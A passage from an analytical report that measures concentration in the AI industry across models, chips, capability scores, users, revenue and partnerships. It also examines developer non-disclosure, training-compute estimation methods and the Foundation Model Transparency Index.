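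Some of this contrast comes from the period the list covers, which starts with GPT-4 in 2023 and ends before several Chinese developers' releases in late 2025. The search method may also have contributed, because Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed the releases of seven companies, six of them American, and looked at other developers more briefly. It also found 22 models that might exceed the threshold but left them off the list.

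Raising the threshold further, to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, leaves only six models with published estimates: two from Anthropic and one each from Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The HHI rises to 2,222, well within the "highly concentrated" range, but most of that figure reflects how few models there are. Six models from six different developers would already have an HHI of 1,667.

A small adjustment removes this effect. Divided by 10,000, the HHI is the probability that two models drawn at random come from the same developer, if the first goes back into the pool before the second draw. In a small pool, the two draws often pick the same model. Drawing two different models avoids the problem:

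adjusted HHI = 10,000 × (pairs of models from the same developer) / (all pairs of models)

Six models form 15 pairs, and only one pair, the two Anthropic models, shares a developer. The adjusted HHI is therefore 10,000 / 15, or 667, which is lower than for the full list of 33 models.

But the six models are not the whole group above the threshold. Eight of the 33 have no compute estimate, and all eight are from OpenAI or Google. They include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may well have used more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all eight did, OpenAI and Google would have five models each out of 14:

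| Set of models | Number | CR4 | HHI | Adjusted HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models of 2025 (attributions) | 90 | 54% | 995 | 894 |
| At least 10²⁵ FLOP, to mid-2025 | 33 | 64% | 1,368 | 1,098 |
| At least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, published estimates only | 6 | 83% | 2,222 | 667 |
| The same, plus the eight models without estimates | 14 | 93% | 2,857 | 2,308 |

The adjusted HHI for the highest threshold is either the lowest or the highest in the table, depending on the assumptions made about eight models whose compute is unknown. So the data don't show whether concentration keeps rising up to the highest threshold. They do support the finding that the models above 10²⁵ FLOP came from fewer producers than the notable models did.

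Even Epoch AI's full database can include only models that the public knows about, though they don't have to be publicly available. The list of 33 includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI compiled the list. But no count would include an equally large model that a company used only internally and had not announced. If the largest developers keep more of their best models to themselves than smaller ones do, counts of publicly known models understate how concentrated the frontier is.

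## Measuring concentration in chips, capability, users and money

Counting models leaves out the chips that developers need, how good the models are, and how many people use and pay for them. Each of these can be more or less concentrated than the models, and each is measured in its own unit and has its own typical error.

### Who designs and makes the chips

The usual unit for computing capacity is the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A Google-designed TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

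Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity was about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia-designed chips provided over 60% of it. That share alone puts the HHI for chip design above 3,600.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs its chips but pays a foundry to make them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Stanford HAI gives no percentage for TSMC, but "almost every" implies an HHI not far below 10,000. Only a few companies, led by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processors.

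The main source of error in the 17.1 million figure is that nobody counts the chips, so Epoch AI, which supplies the data, infers the number from revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. The data for the newest quarter also look incomplete, because Stanford HAI's chart shows capacity growing by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. Epoch AI has separately estimated that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

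### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI credits a chip to the company that controls it, without strict legal criteria. If OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, they count as Microsoft's. On this basis, Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These figures are enough for a lower limit on the HHI. If Google has 25%, the other four share 46%, and the sum of their squares is smallest if each has 11.5%:

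HHI ≥ 25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150

The same reasoning puts the four largest owners' combined share between 60% and 71%, provided no other company owns more than the smallest hyperscaler.

The combined share is more reliable than the split between companies. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Epoch AI also groups all Chinese buyers together and leaves out smuggled chips.

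Ownership says little about which AI developers have the most computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025. The last column divides them by the 17.1 million total:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10% |
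| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 36% |

If the world total is 20 million, the five would have 31%. Either way, most AI chips are used for something other than training and running the leading labs' models. Google and Meta, for example, use many of theirs to recommend content and advertisements. By these estimates, DeepMind uses only about a third of the chips Google owns.

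The HHI is about 2,220 if the five labs are treated as the entire market, but any market with five producers has an HHI of at least 2,000. If the market includes all the world's AI chips, the five labs contribute only about 285 points to the index.

The largest source of error in these estimates is how big companies divide their chips internally. DeepMind's range is wide because Google doesn't disclose how it splits its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI is the only one of the five developers that has published its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The list also includes only American developers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) attributes largely to its researchers' greater familiarity with the US industry.

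A data center's user can change while its owner stays the same. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024. SpaceX began renting capacity to Anthropic much later, so the user column seems to show the current user for every date. Anyone who used it to trace past users would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was using the world's largest AI data center in 2024.

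### Comparing the United States and China

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the 500 systems in its dataset in March 2025, and China 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and coverage varies by company, with about half of Meta's systems included and none of Apple's. A single system, xAI's Colossus, accounts for roughly a sixth of the recorded performance. For these reasons, Pilz and colleagues don't report shares by company, and their data are unsuitable for calculating a company HHI. They consider the country shares more robust because they could check them against other sources.

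Even the country comparison depends on the unit. In the reported figures, American systems have 4.8 times the performance of Chinese ones in operations per second, but 7.7 times in H100-equivalents. This is probably because some chips in China can't do 8-bit arithmetic, so the conversion compares their slower 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They identified four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that the servers in them could draw about 286 megawatts in total. They then used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips were probably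 inside. For the three buildings already running, this gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

This is a comparison of two sites, and it can't be read as a ratio between two countries. China could have many medium-sized sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put China's data centers at over 24 gigawatts against 56 for the United States, and noted that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. On the other hand, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye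 (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

The American lead therefore ranges from less than double to 25-fold:

| Measure | US figure divided by Chinese figure |
|---|---|
| Notable models of 2025, February copy | 1.7 |
| Data center power, all uses, 2026 | 2.3 |
| Known AI supercomputers, operations per second, 2025 | 4.8 |
| Known AI supercomputers, H100-equivalents, 2025 | 7.7 |
| Number of data centers, 2025 | 12 |
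| Colossus 2 against Horinger, 2026 | 14 |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's | 25 |

The power figures and data center counts include buildings with few or no AI chips. The last row overstates the gap in what Chinese developers can use, because they also have Nvidia chips.

### Gaps in capability

Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. The gap between two scores gives the chance that voters prefer the higher-ranked model:

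chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 25 points means winning 54% of the time, and a gap of 100 means 64%.

In March 2026, Anthropic led the Arena leaderboard with 1,503 points, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of it, according to Stanford HAI. By November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 (Arena, 2026). *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Meta's best model that week at 1,511, Anthropic's at 1,506 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 1,488.

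The best Chinese model was therefore 39 points behind the leader, the same gap as in March. A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the leader 56% of the time. Stanford HAI expresses the March gap as 2.7% and writes that the US–China gap has "effectively closed". But the percentage means little, because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any model's chance of winning.

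The gap also depends on the task. On Arena's ranking for building web pages, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Alibaba's Qwen4 Max by 73 points, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. For agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, Arena estimates how much a model improves results. Anthropic's best model scores 27.4% and Alibaba's scores 7.3%. One explanation is that most everyday questions are now easy enough for all the top models, so voters see little difference between their answers.

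Arena's main error is that it measures preference, which can depend on style. Stanford HAI also cites research showing that developers can test several variants privately and that training on Arena data raises Arena scores.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale instead of using votes. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, has the same two models at the top of its Intelligence Index and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Arena ranks Google first for everyday chat and has no OpenAI model in its top ten.

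Scores on the Epoch index can also change after publication. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists it at 166. If two models' scores were copied on different dates, a two-point lead could reflect only a revision.

A few companies can make all the top models even when the models' scores are close. The ten highest-ranked text models on Arena in late November were within 26 points of one another, yet Anthropic made six of them, Google three and Meta one. Calculated from each company's share of the ten models, the HHI is 4,600. The narrow gap means customers would lose little quality by switching between the three companies, but the scores don't measure whether a fourth company could match them.

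### Points and months

The gap in capability between two models can be measured in points, by comparing their scores today, or in months, by finding how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

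The two are linked by the speed of progress:

gap in points ≈ lag in months × points gained per month

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a follower seven months behind is about 8 points behind. If progress doubled to 28 points a year and the follower stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow to about 16 points. Analysts could then correctly report either that followers were falling further behind, measured in points, or that the gap had not changed, measured in months.

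A customer choosing a model cares about the gap in benchmark points. The gap in months is more useful for judging how long a company can profit from being first, and for comparing benchmarks whose points aren't equivalent.

### Users and revenue

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, as PPC Land reported. Everlyn and colleagues give 345 million monthly users for Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Because OpenAI's figure is weekly and the other two are monthly, OpenAI's 47% of the combined total is not a reliable estimate of its market share.

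Weekly and monthly users are different units. Suppose 100 people open app A every day, and 400 people each open app B on one random day a month. App A has 100 users by either measure. App B has 400 monthly users, four times as many as A, but only about 93 in a typical week, slightly fewer than A.

Converting everything to monthly users wouldn't solve the problem, because many people use more than one chatbot. If 60 people out of 100 use ChatGPT and 50 use Gemini, at least 10 must use both, and the "shares" add up to 110%. Market shares have to be calculated from units that each count toward only one company, such as messages, hours or dollars. Companies also choose what to count. For example, the Gemini app's total may not include people who read AI answers above Google's search results.

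OpenAI probably has more monthly users than the Gemini app. Everyone who uses a product in a given week also counts as a user that month, so OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion.

Revenue is a better basis for calculating each company's share because each dollar is counted for only one company. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, and Anthropic put its own at about $9 billion. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had been catching up by 2026. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is well above actual revenue over the past year.

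The bigger obstacle is that Google and Meta don't publish comparable figures for their AI models. Much of their return from AI comes through advertising and search, where it improves products people already use. A revenue HHI would therefore leave out two of the five developers with the most computing power. Sales through cloud companies also make revenue harder to compare. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for access to Claude and Amazon keeps some of it, Anthropic's revenue depends on whether it records the full price or only its own share.

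### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are hard to fit into any of these measures because their developers often don't know who is using them. The two common substitutes are the number of downloads and the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analyzed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of downloads and those from American developers about 16%, while much of the rest came from models by community groups and individuals. But download counts are a poor measure of use. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Download counts therefore overstate the use of small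 models and hobbyists' tools, and they leave out closed models.

Counting tokens measures use more directly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens by late 2025. OpenRouter's customers like to switch models and compare prices, which probably raises the open-weight share. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or cloud provider, and people using ChatGPT don't go through OpenRouter. The data also miss everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, which understates the open-weight share.

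An HHI of developers can overstate the power of a company that releases its weights. If half of all tokens went through one open-weight model, its developer would have a 50% share, but dozens of hosting companies could compete to run the model. The developer couldn't withdraw copies that people had already downloaded, though it would still control its future releases.

### Ties between competitors

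An HHI treats each company as an independent competitor. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, put this in doubt. Federal Trade Commission staff described the three partnerships in a January 2025 report. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars and received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, to be consulted, or to limit the developers' choices. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

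The staff identified three risks. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other companies to get, make it costly for the developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lack. The staff presented these as matters to watch and did not find that the partnerships had broken the law.

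Economists have a way to include part-ownership in the HHI. If company A owns a fraction *f* of a competitor B but has no control over it, A still gains a little when B wins a customer from it, so A has slightly less reason to compete. The adjustment, from work by Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, is:

increase in HHI = f × (A's share) × (B's share)

The New York Times reported in 2025, from court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights. In the February count of notable models, Google had 13.3% and Anthropic 7.8%:

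0.14 × 13.3 × 7.8 ≈ 15 points

The stake alone barely changes the HHI of 995, but full control would mean treating the two companies as one, which would add 2 × 13.3 × 7.8, or about 207 points.

The formula covers only shareholding, but Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. A supplier can influence a customer through prices, delivery dates and access to new chips without owning any of it. Cloud companies also rely heavily on individual developers for orders, which gives them good reasons not to cut those developers off. Onramp's *July 28, 2026 Weekly Market Brief* (2026), an investment newsletter and not a strong source, attributes about 39% of Google's backlog of cloud orders to Anthropic, and roughly 45% of Microsoft's and half of Oracle's to OpenAI. Together, the two developers account for about 45% of the combined $1.78 trillion backlog.

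These ties don't all reduce competition. Without the cloud companies' money and chips, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have been able to challenge Google. A practical way to account for the ties in an HHI is to calculate it twice, once with the companies separate and once with the closest partners combined, and report both results.

### Whether concentration will last

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), describe fierce competition among AI developers but argue that the industry's costs push it toward concentration. Training a model is a fixed cost, which a developer pays before it has a single customer:

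average cost per user = training cost / number of users + cost of serving one user

If training costs $1 billion and serving a user costs $20 a year, a company with 10 million users pays $120 per user in the first year, and one with 500 million pays $22. The larger company can charge a price at which the smaller one would lose money. Korinek and Vipra add that one general model can serve many markets, so its developer can spread the cost over legal work, programming and customer service, which a company with a specialized model can't do. They warn in particular that the market could tip toward one or a few companies, and that companies controlling chips, clouds or popular products could extend their power into models.

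Fixed costs have grown. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 each year from 2019 to 2025, reaching $7 billion for Colossus. If the trend continued, the cost would reach about $200 billion by 2030. Few companies could raise such sums. The hyperscalers' growing share of chips also fits the argument that high fixed costs concentrate frontier development.

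But serving users is also expensive, which weakens the comparison with ordinary software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to serving customers. A company gains less from its size as the share used to serve customers grows.

The strongest evidence against concentration is how quickly followers catch up. Meta's best model scored 1,335 points on Arena in March 2026 and 1,511 in November. Arena's scale doesn't seem to have shifted, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on both dates. Capability also gets cheaper quickly. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches its earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4 Max, compared with $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. If a model is worth much less once competitors match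 it six or seven months later, its developer has little time to recover the training cost.

This evidence is better at ruling out a lasting lead for one company than at showing that the field is open. Meta already owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, so it was hardly a new entrant. Moonshot, a startup, is a more convincing case, but its best model ranked 22nd. The cost of matching last year's best model is falling as the cost of building this year's rises, so the number of imitators can grow while few companies remain at the frontier. The two sides disagree mainly about whether customers will keep paying extra for the best model. If they do, the few companies that can afford to build it will increase their lead over the rest. If a model from six months ago is good enough for most work, scale will matter much less.

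### The layers compared

Anyone who asks how concentrated AI is can get very different answers depending on the layer:

| Layer and date | Leader | Concentration | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making leading AI chips, 2025 | TSMC | Almost a monopoly | No published percentage |
| Designing AI chips, end of 2025 | Nvidia, over 60% | HHI above 3,600 | Inferred from revenue |
| Owning AI chips, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | Top four 60–71%; HHI at least 1,150 | Analysts' split of Nvidia's sales |
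| Using AI chips, end of 2025 | OpenAI, about 10% | Top four known labs about 32% | Unknown division inside Google and Meta |
| Notable models, 2025 | OpenAI, 21% | CR4 54%; HHI 995 | Late additions; incomplete list |
| Arena text scores, November 2026 | Google | Top ten within 26 points, from three companies | Measures preference |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI roughly level | Not a market share | Scores change after publication |
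| Users, autumn 2026 | Probably OpenAI | No valid shares | Weekly and monthly counts; overlapping users |
| Revenue, end of 2025 | OpenAI, ahead of Anthropic | No valid shares | Google and Meta don't report it separately |
| Open-weight downloads, year to August 2025 | China about 17%, US about 16% | Widely spread | Automated downloads; no closed models |

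## Working with what developers do not disclose

Developers of the leading AI models keep many of the most useful figures about them secret. In the February copy of the data, Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, while four had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing the parameter count, training dataset size and training duration for several of their most compute-intensive recent models.

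Undisclosed code mainly makes a model harder to reproduce or audit, while undisclosed numbers leave gaps in the data behind public indicators. Epoch AI's database has a parameter count for 64% of its models, training compute for 38% and training time for 15%, and some of these entries are estimates. Open weights fill some of the gaps, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but they don't show what data the developer trained it on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

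### Missing data that are not random

The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while estimated training compute has kept rising. Stanford HAI thinks the reported counts probably understate the real growth, because the leading labs have stopped reporting theirs.

Suppose developers release models with 0.2, 0.5 and 1 trillion parameters in one year, and models with 0.4, 1 and 4 trillion two years later. If the developer of the 4-trillion-parameter model keeps its size secret, the largest reported size is 1 trillion parameters in both years, although the largest actual size has quadrupled.

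The largest models are the most likely to be missing, which biases the average of the rest. If secrecy affected models at random, the average would be noisier but not biased. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI's estimates suggest used the most compute. Adding more small models to the database wouldn't correct the bias.

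Rising compute doesn't prove that parameter counts rose too, because a developer can also use more compute to train a model of the same size on more data. The size of the largest models is therefore unknown, and a chart of reported parameters mostly covers the developers that still report them.

A count based on incomplete data can be reported with lower and upper bounds. Suppose 60 of 100 models have a known compute figure, and 12 of those 60 exceed some threshold. Scaling up in proportion gives 20 for all 100. The true number could be as low as 12, if none of the other 40 exceed the threshold, or as high as 52, if they all do. If large models are the most likely to lack a figure, the true number is probably above 20.

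The gaps also affect comparisons between countries. American models appear to use more training compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI warns that the recent data can't fully establish this because American developers have not reported their compute directly.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* page describes what its researchers do when a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute. One method starts from the hardware:

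compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs. Meta's Llama 2 70B is a good example because Meta published so much about it. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which can perform about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Epoch AI assumed 40% utilization:

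1,720,320 × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

If utilization is between 30% and 50%, the estimate ranges from 5.8 × 10²³ to 9.7 × 10²³. The range is wider when the developer discloses less. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, could vary by a factor of four because the number format the chip used is unknown.

The second method counts the operations. For each token, a dense transformer (one that uses all its parameters every time) performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total:

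compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is only 9% above the hardware estimate. Epoch AI rates its data on this model "confident", which nominally allows an error of up to a factor of three either way, or 2.8 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴. The close agreement suggests the real error is much smaller. But if Meta had kept the dataset size secret and outsiders could only guess at 1 to 4 trillion tokens, the estimate would range from 4.2 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁴.

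The shortcut can fail for unusual models. For the original 2017 transformer, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, it gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 61 million parameters in a lookup table for words, which require almost no arithmetic. Such tables usually make up a much smaller share of large models.

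Mixture-of-experts models are a more important exception. They use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, using the full trillion overstates its compute 20-fold.

When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute the new model's score would normally require. This works badly for models that are unusually efficient or inefficient. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. An estimate from its scores alone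 would probably have been too low. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

### How errors move models across a threshold

Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence level, which corresponds to a 90% range. The table shows what the levels mean for a model estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

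| Confidence level | Error either way | 90% range (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ | 85% |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 69% |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 63% |

A model with a "likely" estimate of twice the threshold still has almost a one-in-three chance of being below it. Epoch AI gives the GPT-4 estimate as an example of a "speculative" one because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

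These errors tend to inflate the number of models counted above a threshold, because smaller models usually outnumber larger ones. Suppose 10 models used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 40 used 5 × 10²⁴. With errors of the "likely" size, about 3 of the 10 would appear to be below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 12 of the 40 would appear to be above it, so the count would be about 19 instead of 10. Missing estimates, by contrast, reduce the count. Epoch AI counts only models whose compute it can estimate, and it notes that at thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

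Even an exact figure for training compute would leave out most of what a developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and much of the rest paid for experiments and synthetic data. Two companies with final runs of the same size could therefore have very different research budgets.

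### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score how much companies disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run, and another is whether it publishes its terms of use.

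The 2025 edition covers 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.75, assuming both awarded points at about the same rate. The companies had a week to respond initially, and many then discussed the scores in emails and meetings. These exchanges raised the average score by almost 10 points, about a quarter of the final average.

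That figure was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024, but most of the indicators had changed. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the change. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index omits it when presenting the fall as a sign that AI companies "grew less transparent".

The companies changed too. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 14, of which nine returned in 2025. The scores in the two editions make it possible to separate some of the causes:

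| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change in which companies were included. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

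The last row excludes Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write a report often include information outsiders could not have found, so not writing one probably lowered these two companies' scores. But refusing to write one can also be a sign of secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports in 2024, and only 30% did in 2025. Wan and colleagues also compared companies on six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights, where who writes the report should matter little. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

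The small overall fall among the seven combines large rises and falls. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other five fell by an average of 12 points. Meta fell the most, from 60 to 31.

None of these comparisons corrects for the change in indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some became stricter, so a company that could once earn a point by saying that its language model generates text now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized. Others became easier to meet, such as one that now requires a company to disclose only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. A company can also now earn a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming who has it.

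The best evidence of lower disclosure is therefore information that particular companies used to publish and no longer do. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and its energy use, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Some companies clearly disclosed less, but the fall in the average doesn't measure how much less.

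For someone measuring concentration, the total score is also less useful than a few of the indicators. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs, and no company gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model. Yet each of these indicators counts as much as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did. Losing a point can also matter less than it seems. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used, but it still published the figure needed for the hardware method, 7.38 million chip-hours for Llama 4.

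### Disclosure, safety and secrecy

A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is safe. A company can earn a point for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results, whatever they are. Critics make a similar point about disclosure laws. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* argues that publishing a safety framework may not stop an AI system from doing something catastrophic. This is right, but disclosure still helps, because outsiders can check a company's safety claims much more easily if they know what it tested and how.

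Developers give several reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific, saying that details of training data could help attackers poison the data, that there is no standard method for reporting environmental impact, and that publishing compute along with parameters could help competitors and bad actors work out its approach.

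Simple arithmetic supports the argument about compute. Anyone who knows the compute and parameters of a dense model can rearrange the formula to find the number of training tokens:

training tokens ≈ compute / (6 × parameters)

But this is a stronger argument against publishing both exact numbers than against publishing compute alone, or a rough band such as "10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP". That band spans a factor of 10, while Epoch AI's "likely" range spans a factor of 100, so even a disclosure this vague would often improve on the best outside estimate.

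IBM and Writer show that a company can publish far more and stay in business. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. However, IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason to ask how a supplier built its model, and a $10 million model involves fewer valuable trade secrets than a frontier model. Wan and colleagues add two motives for secrecy that developers are less likely to admit. Details of training data can help copyright holders who are suing a developer, and published evidence of risks can increase the developer's liability.

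### What new laws could add

The AI Index counts California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as one law each, but they could provide more data than most of the other laws it counts.

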